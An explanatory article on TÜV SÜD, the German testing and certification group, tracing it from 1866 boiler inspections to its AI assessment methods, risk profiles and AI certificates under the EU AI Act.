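# TÜV SÜD's move into AI assurance and the case it makes for testing AI

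## What is TÜV SÜD, and how did it get from boilers to software?

TÜV SÜD is a testing, inspection and certification (TIC) group based in Munich. Firms in this industry are paid to check products, plants, organisations and people against set requirements. TÜV SÜD's staff inspect cars, lifts and power stations, test toys and medical devices, audit companies and run training courses. The group now also assesses artificial intelligence. It goes back to a society that factory owners in Mannheim founded in 1866 to inspect their steam boilers. TÜV stands for *Technischer Überwachungsverein*, or technical inspection association, and *Süd* means south.

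Several companies carry the TÜV name. The largest are TÜV SÜD, TÜV Rheinland and TÜV Nord, with smaller ones in Thuringia, Saarland and Austria. They share origins and a trademark but are separate firms that compete with one another. TÜV SÜD agreed to merge with TÜV Nord in 2007 and with TÜV Rheinland in 2008, but both plans fell through, partly over competition law. To most Germans, "the TÜV" means the regular car inspection, whichever firm carries it out.

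### Size, owners and customers

The group had revenue of €3,639.2 million in 2025, up 6.1 percent from the year before, and 30,526 employees at the end of the year, according to its annual report, *Geschäftsbericht 2025*. TÜV Rheinland had revenue of €2.98 billion, according to its *2025 Annual Results* (2026). TÜV SÜD estimates the world market for such services at about €116 billion, which would make its share roughly 3 percent.

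TÜV SÜD's three segments each bring in about a third of its revenue. Industry covers plants, buildings, lifts and railways. Mobility covers driving tests and vehicle inspections, including 6.5 million general inspections in Germany in 2025. Certification covers consumer goods, industrial goods, medical devices, management systems, training and cybersecurity.

Patrick Vollmer has led the group since 2 February 2026. TÜV SÜD announced that day that he had come from the consultancy Accenture, where he ran the global industrials division. His predecessor, Johannes Bussmann, left in July 2025.

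An association, TÜV SÜD e. V., owns 74.9 percent of TÜV SÜD, and a foundation, the TÜV SÜD Stiftung, owns the other 25.1 percent, so there are no outside investors. Both have transferred their shareholder rights to a separate partnership whose purpose is to hold and administer the stake. TÜV SÜD presents this structure as the basis of its independence. The owners take little money out. In 2025 the parent company paid them a dividend of €2.1 million, while the group made a net profit of €147.7 million.

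Customers pay for TÜV SÜD's work, regardless of its ownership structure. They are manufacturers who need certificates, plant operators, insurers and motorists. Deutscher Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), an entry in the German parliament's lobby register, lists business activity as the parent company's main source of funds. The whole group received €7.0 million in public money for research and other funded projects in 2025, about 0.2 percent of its revenue. The register entry also shows that TÜV SÜD spent between €390,001 and €400,000 on lobbying that year.

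### The boiler model

On 28 January 1865 a steam boiler exploded in a Mannheim brewery, killing the attendant and seriously injuring four men. The boiler had a crack in its hull, the water ran low and the pressure rose. *Technical Supervisory Association 1866*, a page of the city's innovation trail (Meile der Innovationen), gives the fullest account and attributes the accident to a defect that an inspection could have caught. Prussia had required approval for boilers since 1831, and its officials had inspected them regularly since 1856. Mannheim was in Baden, a more liberal state that had no inspections.

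Twenty-two Baden businessmen founded a society for the supervision and insurance of steam boilers on 6 January 1866. Deutschlandmuseum's *Origin of the TÜV* says they followed an English model. Members agreed to have their boilers inspected regularly, and the society's articles at first also provided for insuring them. Shared insurance gives owners a reason to want a strict inspector, because they help pay for each other's explosions. A company that buys a single inspection today has no such stake in anyone else's plant.

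Few owners joined at first. Membership grew only in 1868, when the Baden trade ministry called on all boiler operators to sign up. The society could then employ its first engineer, 29-year-old Carl Isambert. On his first tour he found design faults, wedged safety valves, and staff who did not know how to run the boilers safely. He listed the defects and explained the necessary precautions. On the second tour he had far fewer complaints, and a year later he told the members that none of the boilers he had inspected was in acute danger of exploding.

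This success story rests largely on Isambert's own reports, and Meile der Innovationen gives no count of explosions before and after. Germany had twenty such associations within ten years, which lends the story some support. TÜV Rheinland, a competitor with little reason to flatter, acknowledges that the Mannheim society came six years before its own predecessor. Around 1900 the German states began to hand their inspection powers to the associations, which saved the states money and kept government officials out of the companies' works.

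The owner of a dangerous machine still pays an outside specialist to examine it, and the state relies on the specialist's findings instead of sending its own inspectors. Since Germany opened most of this work to competition, the owner can usually choose the specialist too.

In the early years, inspectors had no common standard, so each expert decided what counted as a sound boiler. Binding principles for testing materials came in 1881, fifteen years after the founding, and guidelines for calculating the strength of boiler bodies followed in 1884.

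The associations moved from boilers to electrical installations and lifts, and then to cars. In September 1906 Baden ordered anyone putting a motor vehicle on the road to submit a report from a recognised expert, and it gave the job to the boiler society in Mannheim. The society sent twelve of its boiler engineers to Benz & Cie. to learn about cars. Regular inspection became compulsory for German vehicles in 1938 and was required every two years from 1951, but many owners ignored the summons. Compliance improved only in 1961, with the introduction of a dated sticker on the rear number plate and a fine for letting it expire.

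According to TÜV SÜD's own timeline, *A legacy of sustainable business success*, a nationwide reorganisation in 1938 created 14 regional associations under the TÜV name and took away their independence. The West German associations regained it in 1948. TÜV Product Service, founded in 1989, offered manufacturers approvals for markets around the world. The Bavarian and south-western TÜVs merged in 1996 to form today's group, which has been called TÜV SÜD AG since 2005.

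Product testing brought in customers with a different motive. Boiler owners had wanted to avoid explosions and motorists had wanted to avoid fines, but manufacturers often buy tests to enter a market or reassure a retailer, even where the law doesn't require testing.

### Conformity assessment, certification and notified bodies

Conformity assessment is any procedure that shows whether a product, process or organisation meets specified requirements. In a car inspection, for example, an examiner checks whether the vehicle's brakes, lights and emissions meet road traffic rules.

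Certification is a written statement by an independent body, after an assessment, that something meets stated requirements. The maker of a hair dryer can send samples to a laboratory, and if they pass, the certification body issues a certificate and lets the maker print a test mark on the box. Organisations can also get certificates. A factory with a certificate under ISO 9001, the standard for quality management, has shown an auditor that it runs its quality procedures as the standard requires, but the certificate does not cover the individual items it makes.

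A notified body is an organisation that an EU member state has designated to carry out the checks required by a particular EU law. A company that makes artificial hips, for instance, cannot sell them in the EU until a notified body has examined its documents and quality system. TÜV SÜD does this work for medical devices, and it describes itself as the first notified body for the EU's new machinery rules. Each designation covers only one law, so a designation for medical devices or machinery gives no authority under the AI Act.

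The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sorts AI systems by risk. It bans practices in the highest tier, such as social scoring. The next tier, high-risk systems, includes software that screens job applicants and AI that acts as a safety component in certain regulated products. Providers of these systems have the strictest duties, including risk management, technical documentation and enabling human oversight. A lower tier has transparency duties. Chatbot providers must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, and those who publish deepfakes must label them. Most other systems, such as spam filters, face few or no new duties. General-purpose models, which can serve many purposes, have separate rules.

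### Connected machines and the Singapore centre

TÜV SÜD used its 150th anniversary to announce a digital programme. In the press release *Inspiring Trust Since 1866*, dated 6 January 2016, then chief executive Axel Stepken named industrial IT security as one of the critical challenges ahead and promised centres of digital expertise in Munich and Singapore.

TÜV SÜD opened the Singapore one, the Digital Service Centre of Excellence, in 2016 with the country's Economic Development Board (EDB). MediaBUZZ (2016) reported that TÜV SÜD planned to invest over $40 million in it within three years and expected it to have more than 50 staff. A later EDB announcement gives the sum as S$40 million, so the dollars were Singaporean. The centre covered predictive data analytics, industrial cybersecurity and functional safety. Its first example of a project was testing whether smart-home devices from different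 makers worked together reliably, safely and securely.

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on control systems working correctly, including when something fails. On a modern boiler, a sensor measures the pressure, and a controller shuts off the burner when the reading passes a limit. Engineers estimate how often each part will fail by chance. Because two independent sensors rarely fail at the same time, engineers can add a second sensor or a backup circuit to bring the remaining risk down to an acceptable level.

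That calculation is valid only if failures are accidental. Once the controller is on a network, an intruder can disable both sensors at once or raise the pressure limit, the software equivalent of the wedged valves Isambert found. A safety engineer can therefore calculate the failure rates correctly and still misjudge the danger. This is why the centre's head, Andreas Hauser, said its main objective was to combine TÜV SÜD's skills in functional safety and industrial cybersecurity.

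TÜV SÜD had some evidence of its own that intruders would come. Its researchers built a decoy, called a honeynet, that combined real hardware and software with a simulated small waterworks. They left it on the internet for eight months and recorded more than 60,000 hits from 150 countries, some through disguised addresses, according to HST (2018). A hit is any access, not necessarily a break-in, and automated scanners probe almost anything online. TÜV SÜD, which sells protection against intruders, concluded that an operator cannot count on being too small to notice, and the experiment does support that narrower claim.

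### IEC 62443, a standard for industrial security

Inspectors of industrial security work mainly from IEC 62443. Siemens' *TÜV SÜD*, a catalogue page for the company's services, describes it as an international series of standards with requirements and processes for securing industrial control systems. One part, IEC 62443-4-1, covers how a manufacturer develops its products. According to Power Magazine, this includes staff expertise, the security of bought-in components, secure design, the handling of reported problems, and updates and patches. Another part, IEC 62443-3-3, covers the finished system, including how it identifies users, restricts the flow of data and keeps running under attack. It grades these requirements in four security levels, from protection against casual misuse to protection against skilled attackers with large resources.

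Siemens was TÜV SÜD's first customer for both. In August 2016 TÜV SÜD issued a certificate under part 4-1 for the process Siemens used to develop its automation and drive products at seven sites in Germany. Siemens said in its announcement that TÜV SÜD worked from a January 2016 draft of the standard. In November the Simatic PCS 7, a system for controlling industrial plants, became the first product TÜV SÜD certified under the series, according to Siemens (2016). TÜV SÜD tested the system's security functions and checked how Siemens developed and integrated it, and Siemens agreed to regular repeat audits.

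The audits are repeated because test results for software go out of date faster than those for boilers. A boiler corrodes slowly, so an inspector who returns on schedule finds much the same object. Software can change with every update, and new ways to attack it appear even when it stays the same. Under Part 4-1, auditors examine the manufacturer's routine for patches and changes, on the reasoning that a good routine will keep later versions sound. This gives less direct evidence than testing each version, but is far cheaper.

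By 2025 TÜV SÜD was examining safety and security in one procedure. It assessed a self-driving terminal vehicle, which moves loads around a logistics yard, under the EU Machinery Directive. Its experts reviewed the hazard and risk analysis, the functional safety concept under ISO 13849, the validation plan, and the cybersecurity concept with reference to IEC 62443. The assessment covered the vehicle's concept, and TÜV SÜD calls the result a basis for further steps towards conformity and driverless use.

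### The cybersecurity and "digital trust" business

TÜV SÜD's security staff now carry out risk assessments, train customers' employees, test products and issue certificates. Much of the demand comes from new laws. In Europe, they help manufacturers meet the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements, and help operators of important services meet the NIS-2 directive. Banks and their IT suppliers come to them for evidence of compliance with DORA, the EU regulation on digital resilience in finance. In 2025, the U.S. Federal Communications Commission chose TÜV SÜD as one of ten administrators for the U.S. Cyber Trust Mark, a voluntary security label for wireless consumer devices.

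Growth has been uneven. The Certification segment, which includes cybersecurity, grew by 2.3 percent in 2025, less than the company had expected. Demand fell for information security certificates under ISO 27001 and TISAX, its car-industry counterpart. TÜV SÜD attributes this to the weak German car industry and price pressure in China. In the same year, the group spun off its secure cloud services business and sold it at a loss.

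The German Bundestag lists seven memberships for TÜV SÜD, mostly in trade associations such as the TÜV-Verband in Berlin and the TIC Council in Brussels. The list does not include the Charter of Trust, a cybersecurity alliance that Siemens and other companies launched in 2018. Since the list is mostly trade associations, TÜV SÜD may still belong to the alliance.

TÜV SÜD moved its digital centre in Singapore into a larger building, a S$100 million regional hub that it formally opened in September 2021. The company had been in Singapore since 2006, when it bought PSB, a testing company that had once been part of a government board, for S$120 million. In *DPM Heng Swee Keat at the inauguration ceremony of TÜV SÜD*, Heng (2021), then Singapore's deputy prime minister, mentioned more than 60 laboratories and confirmed the earlier S$40 million. At the same event TÜV SÜD became a founding member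 of the Digital Trust Committee of SGTech, a Singapore technology trade association. Heng used "digital trust", a loose term, to mean confidence that data are adequately protected and appropriately used, and the committee's task was to turn that into standards companies could follow.

Hauser had since become managing director of TÜV SÜD Asia Pacific. In an interview with Global Business Reports (2021), he described services that had grown out of the digital work: remote monitoring of lifts, drone inspection of façades, and a method for checking whether sensor networks deliver reliable data. He argued that companies were not using AI on a large scale because "non-deterministic, black boxes" did not inspire enough confidence, and said TÜV SÜD had therefore developed a quality system for AI. The interview appeared in March 2021, a month before the European Commission proposed the AI Act.

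## How did TÜV SÜD start assessing AI, and how does its method work?

TÜV SÜD came to AI assessment through self-driving cars. In March 2018, it and the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) announced Genesis, an open platform for checking the AI modules in autonomous vehicles. Companies would upload their modules and data. Modules that passed would receive a TÜV SÜD certificate for functional safety, which *TÜV SÜD and DFKI partner to develop certification for self-driving AI* (Billington, 2018) describes as a kind of driving licence for an algorithm.

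### Why learned behaviour is hard to test

An inspector can check a boiler's controller by reading the rules in its code, including the pressure limit, and running a few tests around that limit. Deep learning, the method behind much of the AI in self-driving cars, produces no such rules. Developers show a neural network a huge number of examples and adjust its numerical weights until its answers match the right ones. The finished network may recognise pedestrians very well, but nobody can find a definition of a pedestrian in its weights.

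TÜV SÜD called such systems non-deterministic. The term is loose, since a trained network with fixed weights normally gives the same output for the same input. The problem is inputs that nobody has tried. A car that brakes for one pedestrian may fail to brake for another in a darker coat, and TÜV SÜD's experts estimated that each fully automated driving function could meet 100 million different traffic situations. Staging them all at one a minute, day and night, would take about 190 years. Houssem Abdellatif, then the company's global head of autonomous driving, said: "We need to know not just whether a vehicle will brake; but why."

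The partners planned a two-part exam, like the human driving test. The theory part would test the algorithm in virtual traffic situations, and a practical test would follow before the vehicle could go on the road.

The theory part needed artificial data because critical situations are too rare and too varied for test drives to capture, as DFKI explained in *"TÜV" certification for Autonomous Cars*. Its researchers planned to generate this data in three steps. They would first model how people behave when they want something, such as a pedestrian trying to reach a bus that is already turning the corner. They would then work out the movements that follow from this behaviour, for example how someone walks up to a kerb knowing that they will stop there. Finally, they would compute what a car's sensors, such as its front radar, would register. DFKI allowed three years for this groundwork in REACT,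 a federally funded project.

Synthetic data can leave the same gap in a network's training and in its test. If the model of pedestrians leaves out people who step off the kerb and then turn back, the network never trains on that movement and can pass without being tested on it. According to DFKI's *REACT*, the researchers addressed this by continually comparing their models with reality and correcting them.

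### What Genesis delivered

The platform became a working group called openGENESIS at the Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source software projects. The foundation's *OpenGENESIS WG* describes the group's mission as providing a "TÜV for AI". The tasks in the group's charter included developing methods, tools and metrics for validating AI, and setting up an open platform for training and validation data.

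In 2018, Christian Müller of DFKI said that industry interest was enormous and that many companies were getting ready to take part. When the group formally began work in July 2019, it had four founding members: TÜV SÜD, DFKI, iMotion and Incenda AI. Eicher named them in *openGENESIS*, a message to the group's mailing list. The foundation's page later listed iMotion only as an interested party, alongside Bosch, Intel Labs and others that never joined. TÜV SÜD was the sole member of the steering committee.

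The group's one established project was a white paper on data labelling, by TÜV SÜD and Incenda AI. A label is the correct answer attached to an example, such as a box that a worker draws around a cyclist in a camera image. Matthis Eicher, the TÜV SÜD engineer who chaired the steering committee, gave the reason for the project in *Quality assurance of AI data for machine learning by labelling process considerations* (2019): a network trained on wrong labels learns the errors, and a test that uses such labels gives a score that people cannot trust. If the workers regularly overlook cyclists half hidden by parked cars, a network that also overlooks them will get full marks.

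Eicher's proposal involved no software development and set a deadline of November 2019. Version 1.3 of the paper came out in August 2020, and TÜV SÜD presented it to the press that December. The paper covers the life of a system that learns from labelled examples, from the first idea to decommissioning, and gives detailed advice on how to produce good labels and which mistakes to expect.

In TÜV SÜD's press release (2020), Patrick Scharpfenecker, an AI expert at the company, called it the first freely available and reliable process in the field. His colleague Christian Pahlke repeated Abdellatif's line about knowing why a vehicle brakes, almost word for word. Good labels make it more likely that a network has learned from correct answers, but they don't explain its later decisions, so TÜV SÜD was not much closer to explaining those than it had been in 2018.

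The group was already struggling. In July 2020 its steering committee had recognised that little was happening and agreed to attempt a restart, which failed, according to Corbett's *openGENESIS Working Group Termination Announcement*. Yet the press release of December 2020 still presented the open platform as the core of the research. The Eclipse Foundation's mailing list archive dates the termination notice to 11 August 2021. After more than three years, openGENESIS had produced a useful paper on labelling, but the foundation's page lists no finished testing tool, shared data set or certified algorithm.

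### Driverless vehicles after Genesis

TÜV SÜD stayed in the field, but its approval work covers the whole vehicle and the manufacturer's safety organisation. In March 2023 the German Federal Motor Authority (KBA), which approves vehicle types, extended TÜV SÜD's designation to fully automated vehicles. These are Level 4 on the industry's scale, meaning they drive without human help under defined conditions, such as on certain roads. *German Federal Motor Authority (KBA) turns to TÜV SÜD* (James, 2023) reports that the company's experts assess the safety concept and the safety management system, run physical tests on proving grounds and write the reports on which the KBA bases its approval.

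Simulation remained part of this work. In a government-funded project called Verification & Validation Methods, TÜV SÜD and 22 partners tried to establish simulation as a valid method for approving automated vehicles, because nobody can physically stage every critical traffic situation.

The ATLAS-L4 project applied the idea to trucks that drive themselves on motorways between logistics centres. It ran for three years with a budget of €59.1 million and twelve partners, including the truck maker MAN and the suppliers Bosch and Knorr-Bremse. The safety concept relied on a simulation, which TÜV SÜD was responsible for validating through tests with a real vehicle. If, for example, a simulated truck stops in 60 metres and the real one needs 75, every simulated result that depends on braking is suspect. If the two match on the test track, there is some reason to trust the simulation in untested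 situations, though less so the more those situations differ from the tested ones.

The partners presented their safety concept in September 2025. Emmeram Klotz, who heads testing in TÜV SÜD's vehicle approval service, warned that cobblestones, toll barriers and tunnels can greatly change what a truck must be able to do. If developers forget such things, he said, the truck will stop at the tunnel entrance. He also said the company was ready to put the first autonomous trucks on the road. The project did preparatory work for approval, but the authorities still have to approve an actual truck.

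In June 2026, the TÜV-Verband, the trade association of the TÜV companies, tried out a method for testing a whole car in Berlin, using EDGAR, a research vehicle from the Technical University of Munich. *Meilenstein autonomer Mobilität* (2026) describes it as the first trial of such a method in real traffic and reports that the car completed the drive safely. AUTO BILD's *Autonomes Fahren* (2026) called it a driving test for robotaxis. An examiner on such a drive can judge how the car behaves on those streets that day. Like the driving test for humans, it doesn't examine the reasons for that behavior, Abdellatif's "why".

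### From cars to any kind of AI

On 29 September 2021, seven weeks after the Eclipse Foundation closed openGENESIS, TÜV SÜD announced a two-day course on quality management for AI. It had already taught the course to companies in Asia and Europe. Martin Saerbeck, chief technology officer of the digital unit in Singapore, intended the course for established companies that use AI without being experts in it, and for AI start-ups that don't know the legal requirements or how to assure the quality of their development. The course covered data management, robustness, security and testing, and participants received a certificate of participation.

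Genesis had needed simulated pedestrians and radar images, which are of no use to a bank or a hospital. The new approach relied on questions that apply to AI in cars, banks and hospitals, such as who checks the training data and who can switch a system off. This made it cheaper to develop and gave TÜV SÜD a much larger market, but it examined the behaviour of any particular model less directly.

In February 2023 TÜV SÜD announced a partnership with the IEEE Standards Association, the standards arm of a worldwide engineers' organisation. The two would cooperate on standards, training and certification programmes. IEEE contributed its 7000 series of standards and CertifAIEd, a framework of ethical requirements that organisations can seek certification against. TÜV SÜD's own criteria covered safety, security, law, performance and sustainability. Andreas Hauser, by then chief executive of the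 digital unit, promoted the combination as a way to prepare for the EU's coming AI Act.

By October the company had a complete set of services under the name AI Quality. *Towards a comprehensive and agnostic approach to AI quality* (2023) lists training, a readiness analysis and a full assessment. "Agnostic" means that the company draws on standards, regulations and criteria with broad expert support, rather than tying itself to one framework. Training had grown to four courses, and participants could now have their skills certified.

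In the AI Quality Readiness Assessment, TÜV SÜD's experts draw up a risk profile for one use of AI and judge whether the organisation is mature enough to manage those risks. To judge its maturity, they review its governance, its technical competence and its handling of models and data over the system's life. They then assign bandings, or grades, for how far the organisation has met the relevant rules and standards. The customer gets a report, which it may show to others. A company can complete the assessment with poor grades, so completion alone is not evidence of quality.

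Mindsigns Health, which analyses EEG recordings of brain activity and monitors mental health, was the first company to complete it. Its chief executive, Michel Birnbaum, said he was proud to be "at the forefront of the AI Quality revolution". TÜV SÜD (2023) announced that the report would help the company identify and set up adequate quality processes, which suggests that some were missing. The announcement contains no grades and no figures on how accurately the software reads an EEG.

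### How the risk profile works

Philippe Coution, a senior consultant at TÜV SÜD, explained the method in October 2023 at a security conference of ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body. In *Key Steps towards Trustworthy AI with AI Quality Assurance* (2023), he divided the matter to be assessed into four layers:

- **Organisation:** who is responsible for AI and for data.
- **System:** the AI component itself, its integration with other software, the infrastructure and the means of oversight.
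- **Processes:** how the organisation handles the AI and its data from beginning to end.
- **Application:** the risks of the particular use, and what the organisation does about them.

Assessors look at all four in context, because the same image recognition software poses different risks when it steers a truck than when it sorts holiday photographs. TÜV SÜD compiled the requirements from the draft AI Act, national rules, standards and established practice in quality and risk management.

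The risk profile belongs to the application layer. It has six categories, each with a guiding question.

| Category | What the assessors ask | Examples of characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Could the system harm anyone or anything, directly or indirectly? | Predictability, testability, traceability |
| Security | Does it add to cybersecurity risks? | Confidentiality, authenticity, recoverability |
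| Legal | Do the system and its use comply with regulations? | Obligations, governance, auditability |
| Ethics | Does it breach accepted principles towards the people it affects? | Transparency, non-discrimination, accountability |
| Performance | Is it fit for use, and can the maker support its claims? | Suitability, efficiency, reliability |
| Sustainability | Did the makers and operators consider the environment? | Resource footprint, proportionality, reusability |

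Assessors work through each category one characteristic at a time. Security has nine, including integrity (the data are accurate and complete), availability (authorised users can access the system when they need it) and recoverability (an earlier state can be restored). Some characteristics belong to two categories, such as accountability (security and ethics) and reliability (security and performance), so a single weakness can show up twice.

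The assessors rate each characteristic on three scales. Likelihood has five steps, from rare to often, and severity has five, from none or minor to critical. Scope describes how far the damage would spread through the system (from one component to its surroundings), among people (from the main user to those affected indirectly) and through the business (from the project team to outsiders). For recoverability in a self-driving truck, the assessors would ask how often a faulty update might get through, what could happen if nobody could restore the old version, and whether the fault would affect one camera or everyone in the container terminal.

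The three ratings together give a rank from negligible to very high. Coution's slide joins them with asterisks, which suggests that the assessors multiply them. A known drawback of multiplying is that very different failures can get the same rank. If each rating ran from 1 to 5, a rare but critical failure (1 × 5) would rank the same as a frequent but trivial one (5 × 1) of equal scope, though most people would prefer the trivial one. A customer therefore learns more from the separate ratings than from the final rank.

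After ranking the risks, the assessors consider the measures the company already has and identify the risks that remain. They match these to stages in the life cycle of the AI or its data, which shows the company where it has work to do.

### The driveblocks assessment

Coution's main example was driveblocks, a company that makes software for self-driving heavy vehicles in container terminals, mines, farming and logistics. Its product helps a vehicle find its way without a detailed map. Neural networks and a method for combining sensor data detect lanes, obstacles and the space in which the vehicle can drive. TÜV SÜD ranked 64 characteristics:

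| Category | Negligible | Low | Medium | High | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 14 |
| Security | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| Legal | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| Ethics | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Performance | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Sustainability | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| All | 25 | 19 | 16 | 4 | 64 |

No characteristic ranked as a very high risk. Three of the four high risks were in safety and one was legal, and TÜV SÜD told the company to prioritize these four. Coution did not name the four risks. The result is plausible for software that steers heavy vehicles, and it gives a small company a short list to start with.

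Sustainability has sixteen characteristics, more than any other category, and all of them ranked negligible. Including them raises the share of characteristics ranked low or negligible from 58 percent to 69 percent. The number of high risks is four with or without sustainability, and it is the more useful figure.

Coution said the assessment had demonstrated driveblocks' dedication to quality and enhanced its credibility. That is generous, given that the assessment had just found four high risks, and it describes what driveblocks can tell its own customers. Coution also cited the example of TÜV SÜD's own software for finding defects in building façades, where the assessor and the developer belonged to the same group.

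### Ranking risks and testing models

A risk profile can show that nobody is responsible for retraining a model, that a company has no record of where its data came from, or that developers never considered a certain kind of harm. TÜV SÜD lists poor training data, badly calibrated models, neglected data life cycles and missing roles as typical shortcomings. Someone who tested only the finished model would miss many of these. Ranking also helps with the 100 million traffic situations, because a tester who cannot try them all has to decide where to look first.

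The method cannot establish how often the software fails. For driveblocks, Coution reported guiding questions and rankings but no test of the model's behaviour. An engineer can take a pressure sensor's likelihood of failure from records of many identical sensors. A new neural network has no such record until someone tests it, so a rating of "rare" in the likelihood column comes from either an estimate or the developer's own tests. Predictability, which Genesis was supposed to investigate, is now one of fourteen safety characteristics for assessors to rate.

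Testing a model directly requires other tools. One property that testers can measure is robustness, which Afef Awadid and Boris Robert define as a model's ability to maintain its performance when its inputs are disturbed. Their paper, in Görge, Haedecke and colleagues' *Symposium on Scaling AI Assessments* (2025), presents procedures and software tools for assessing robustness before a model goes into a safety-critical system. A simple test would take images on which a model does well, add rain, glare or noise, and count the additional mistakes, giving a number that another laboratory can check.

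Others besides TÜV SÜD also lacked a settled way to combine the two kinds of work. Görge and colleagues wrote in their preface that commercial AI assessments were only just emerging and that there was no definitive procedure yet for AI quality assurance. They wanted better methods for examining governance and also better testing tools, because many measures of quality cannot be calculated without software. For driveblocks, such testing would have meant running the perception system on recorded or simulated drives and counting the lanes and obstacles it missed.

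## What do its AI certificates prove, and which checks does the law require?

A certificate means that the holder met the requirements, whereas a report from TÜV SÜD's readiness assessment does not. Customers often see only the mark, but the certificate's worth depends on what the assessors examined and which criteria they used. TÜV SÜD's AI certificates include the following four, and no law requires a company to have any of them.

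| Certificate | What the assessors examine | Criteria | What the holder may claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE CertifAIEd | One AI application | IEEE's ethical criteria | The application met those criteria |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation | An international standard for managing AI | The organisation manages its AI work as the standard requires |
| Mark for low-risk AI | One AI system | A test programme for that kind of application | The system passed the programme |
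| AI Act attestation | The technical documentation and the product | Some or all of the Act's general technical requirements | The product met the requirements named in the certificate |

### Ethics in customs software

In October 2024 TÜV SÜD announced its first certificate under CertifAIEd, the IEEE scheme it had adopted the year before. It went to Digicust, an Austrian start-up whose software automates customs clearance for industry and logistics companies. Coution, by then head of AI Quality, carried out the audit. The process took about a year and covered the software's technical features and ethical aspects.

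TÜV SÜD names accountability, privacy, algorithmic bias and transparency among the criteria. For customs software, transparency could mean that a clerk can find out why the program flagged a shipment. Bias could mean that the program makes more mistakes with documents from some countries than from others.

TÜV SÜD describes the certificate as proof of an organisation's "efforts to offer trustworthy solutions". Ahmad Haj Mosa, a co-founder of Digicust, went further and said it ensured that the company's AI was trustworthy and met the applicable safety standards. A certificate based on ethical criteria does not support the claim about safety standards. TÜV SÜD also argued that ethics matter in customs because unsafe products must not enter the country. The software's usefulness for this purpose depends on how many unsafe products it misses, but the announcement gives no error rate.

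### ISO/IEC 42001, a certificate for the organisation

TÜV SÜD also certifies organisations under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. It works much like ISO 9001, the quality management standard. An organisation must adopt a policy for AI, assign responsibilities, assess the risks and consider how its systems could affect people and society. It must also audit itself and correct any problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, such as recording where data come from, and the organisation must justify leaving any out.

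For this kind of certification, auditors first read the documents and judge whether the organisation is ready. They then interview staff and take samples to see whether people follow the procedures. A certificate normally runs for three years, with a smaller audit each year.

The organisation decides which of its activities the management system covers, so a certificate may apply to only one department or product line. If the software a hospital buys from a certified company falls within that scope, the hospital can expect the company to assess risks and keep records of the training data. The hospital does not learn how often the software is wrong, because the auditors do not measure it. The same reasoning applies to the audits of Siemens' development process.

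### The mark for low-risk AI

After the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, TÜV SÜD introduced a certification mark for AI systems that aren't subject to the Act's strict duties. It was first used for algorithms that control automatic sliding doors to save energy, and for driverless vehicles that move goods inside factories and warehouses. Assessors test each application against its own programme, which covers factors such as energy efficiency, robustness, data handling and functional safety. Of the four certificates, this one is closest to an ordinary product test.

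Whether a system is low-risk depends on what its AI does. An algorithm that decides how long a door stays open affects the heating bill, but one that detects people in the doorway can injure someone if it fails. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment to the AI Act, makes the same distinction. It treats AI as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, whatever else it does, but not if it serves only non-safety purposes such as convenience or better performance. A warehouse vehicle can contain both kinds if one program plans its route and another detects people in its path, so a buyer should ask which one TÜV SÜD tested.

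TÜV SÜD says the mark's framework also allows for voluntary commitments by manufacturers under "Article 69" of the AI Act. That is the number used in the European Commission's 2021 proposal. In the final Act, voluntary codes of conduct are in Article 95, and Article 69 concerns the scientific experts whom member states can call on. The mistake doesn't affect the tests.

### The attestation under the AI Act

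In late 2025 TÜV SÜD began offering a voluntary attestation for manufacturers who want an outside opinion before the Act's compulsory procedure. Its experts review the technical documentation that Article 11 requires and assess the product. According to TÜV SÜD, the certificate confirms that the product meets "some or all" of the general technical requirements. Two attested products may therefore have passed different checks, and a customer has to read each certificate to find out which requirements the product met.

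The attestation helps a manufacturer prepare for the EU declaration of conformity, mainly by finding gaps while they are still cheap to fix. It does not replace the declaration or entitle anyone to use the CE mark. The manufacturer must write the declaration itself and take legal responsibility for it before putting the CE mark on the product.

Assessors also had few testable criteria in 2025. For example, the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure. European standards are supposed to make such requirements testable, but they were late, and the European Union gave this as one reason for postponing the rules in 2026. An early attestation therefore relied heavily on the assessor's own reading of the law.

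### The joint TÜV programme

The TÜV companies have since agreed on common criteria for voluntary certificates. Their heads launched a joint AI certification programme at a conference in Berlin on 26 November 2026, according to the TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*. Regular use is to begin in 2027. In September, the TÜV-Verband had expected to offer the certification from the end of 2026, according to its *TÜV-Organisationen entwickeln Zertifizierung für vertrauenswürdige KI*.

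TÜV AI.Lab developed the procedures. TÜV SÜD and other TÜV companies founded the lab as a joint venture in October 2023. Juergens (2026), in *KI macht Fehler. Wie der TÜV sie daran hindern will*, described the lab's task as working out how to recognise AI that people can trust. The lab and TÜV SÜD also run a free online tool, the AI Act Risk Navigator, which gives companies a first idea of their system's risk class.

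Hesse (2026), in *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm*, describes three options, which companies can choose independently of one another:

- **AI Core Check** covers basic quality and safety requirements for systems outside the high-risk category.
- **AI Risk Coverage** deals with the risks of a particular use. Assessors read documents and visit the provider to check how it limits those risks.
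- **AI Assurance** adds tests of selected properties, such as how well the system copes with unexpected inputs.

Joachim Bühler, managing director of the TÜV-Verband, says in *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb* that anyone who uses AI in a factory or relies on it for advice about nursing care must know what the system can do under those conditions and where its limits are. Of the programme's three options, AI Assurance comes closest to meeting this high standard, because it is the only one that Hesse describes as testing how the system behaves. AI Risk Coverage resembles the risk profile that TÜV SÜD drew up for driveblocks. A company that advertises "TÜV-certified AI" could hold any of the three, and even under AI Assurance the assessors test only selected properties. For example, an assistant for care advice might handle misspelt questions perfectly and still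 get the rules on benefits wrong.

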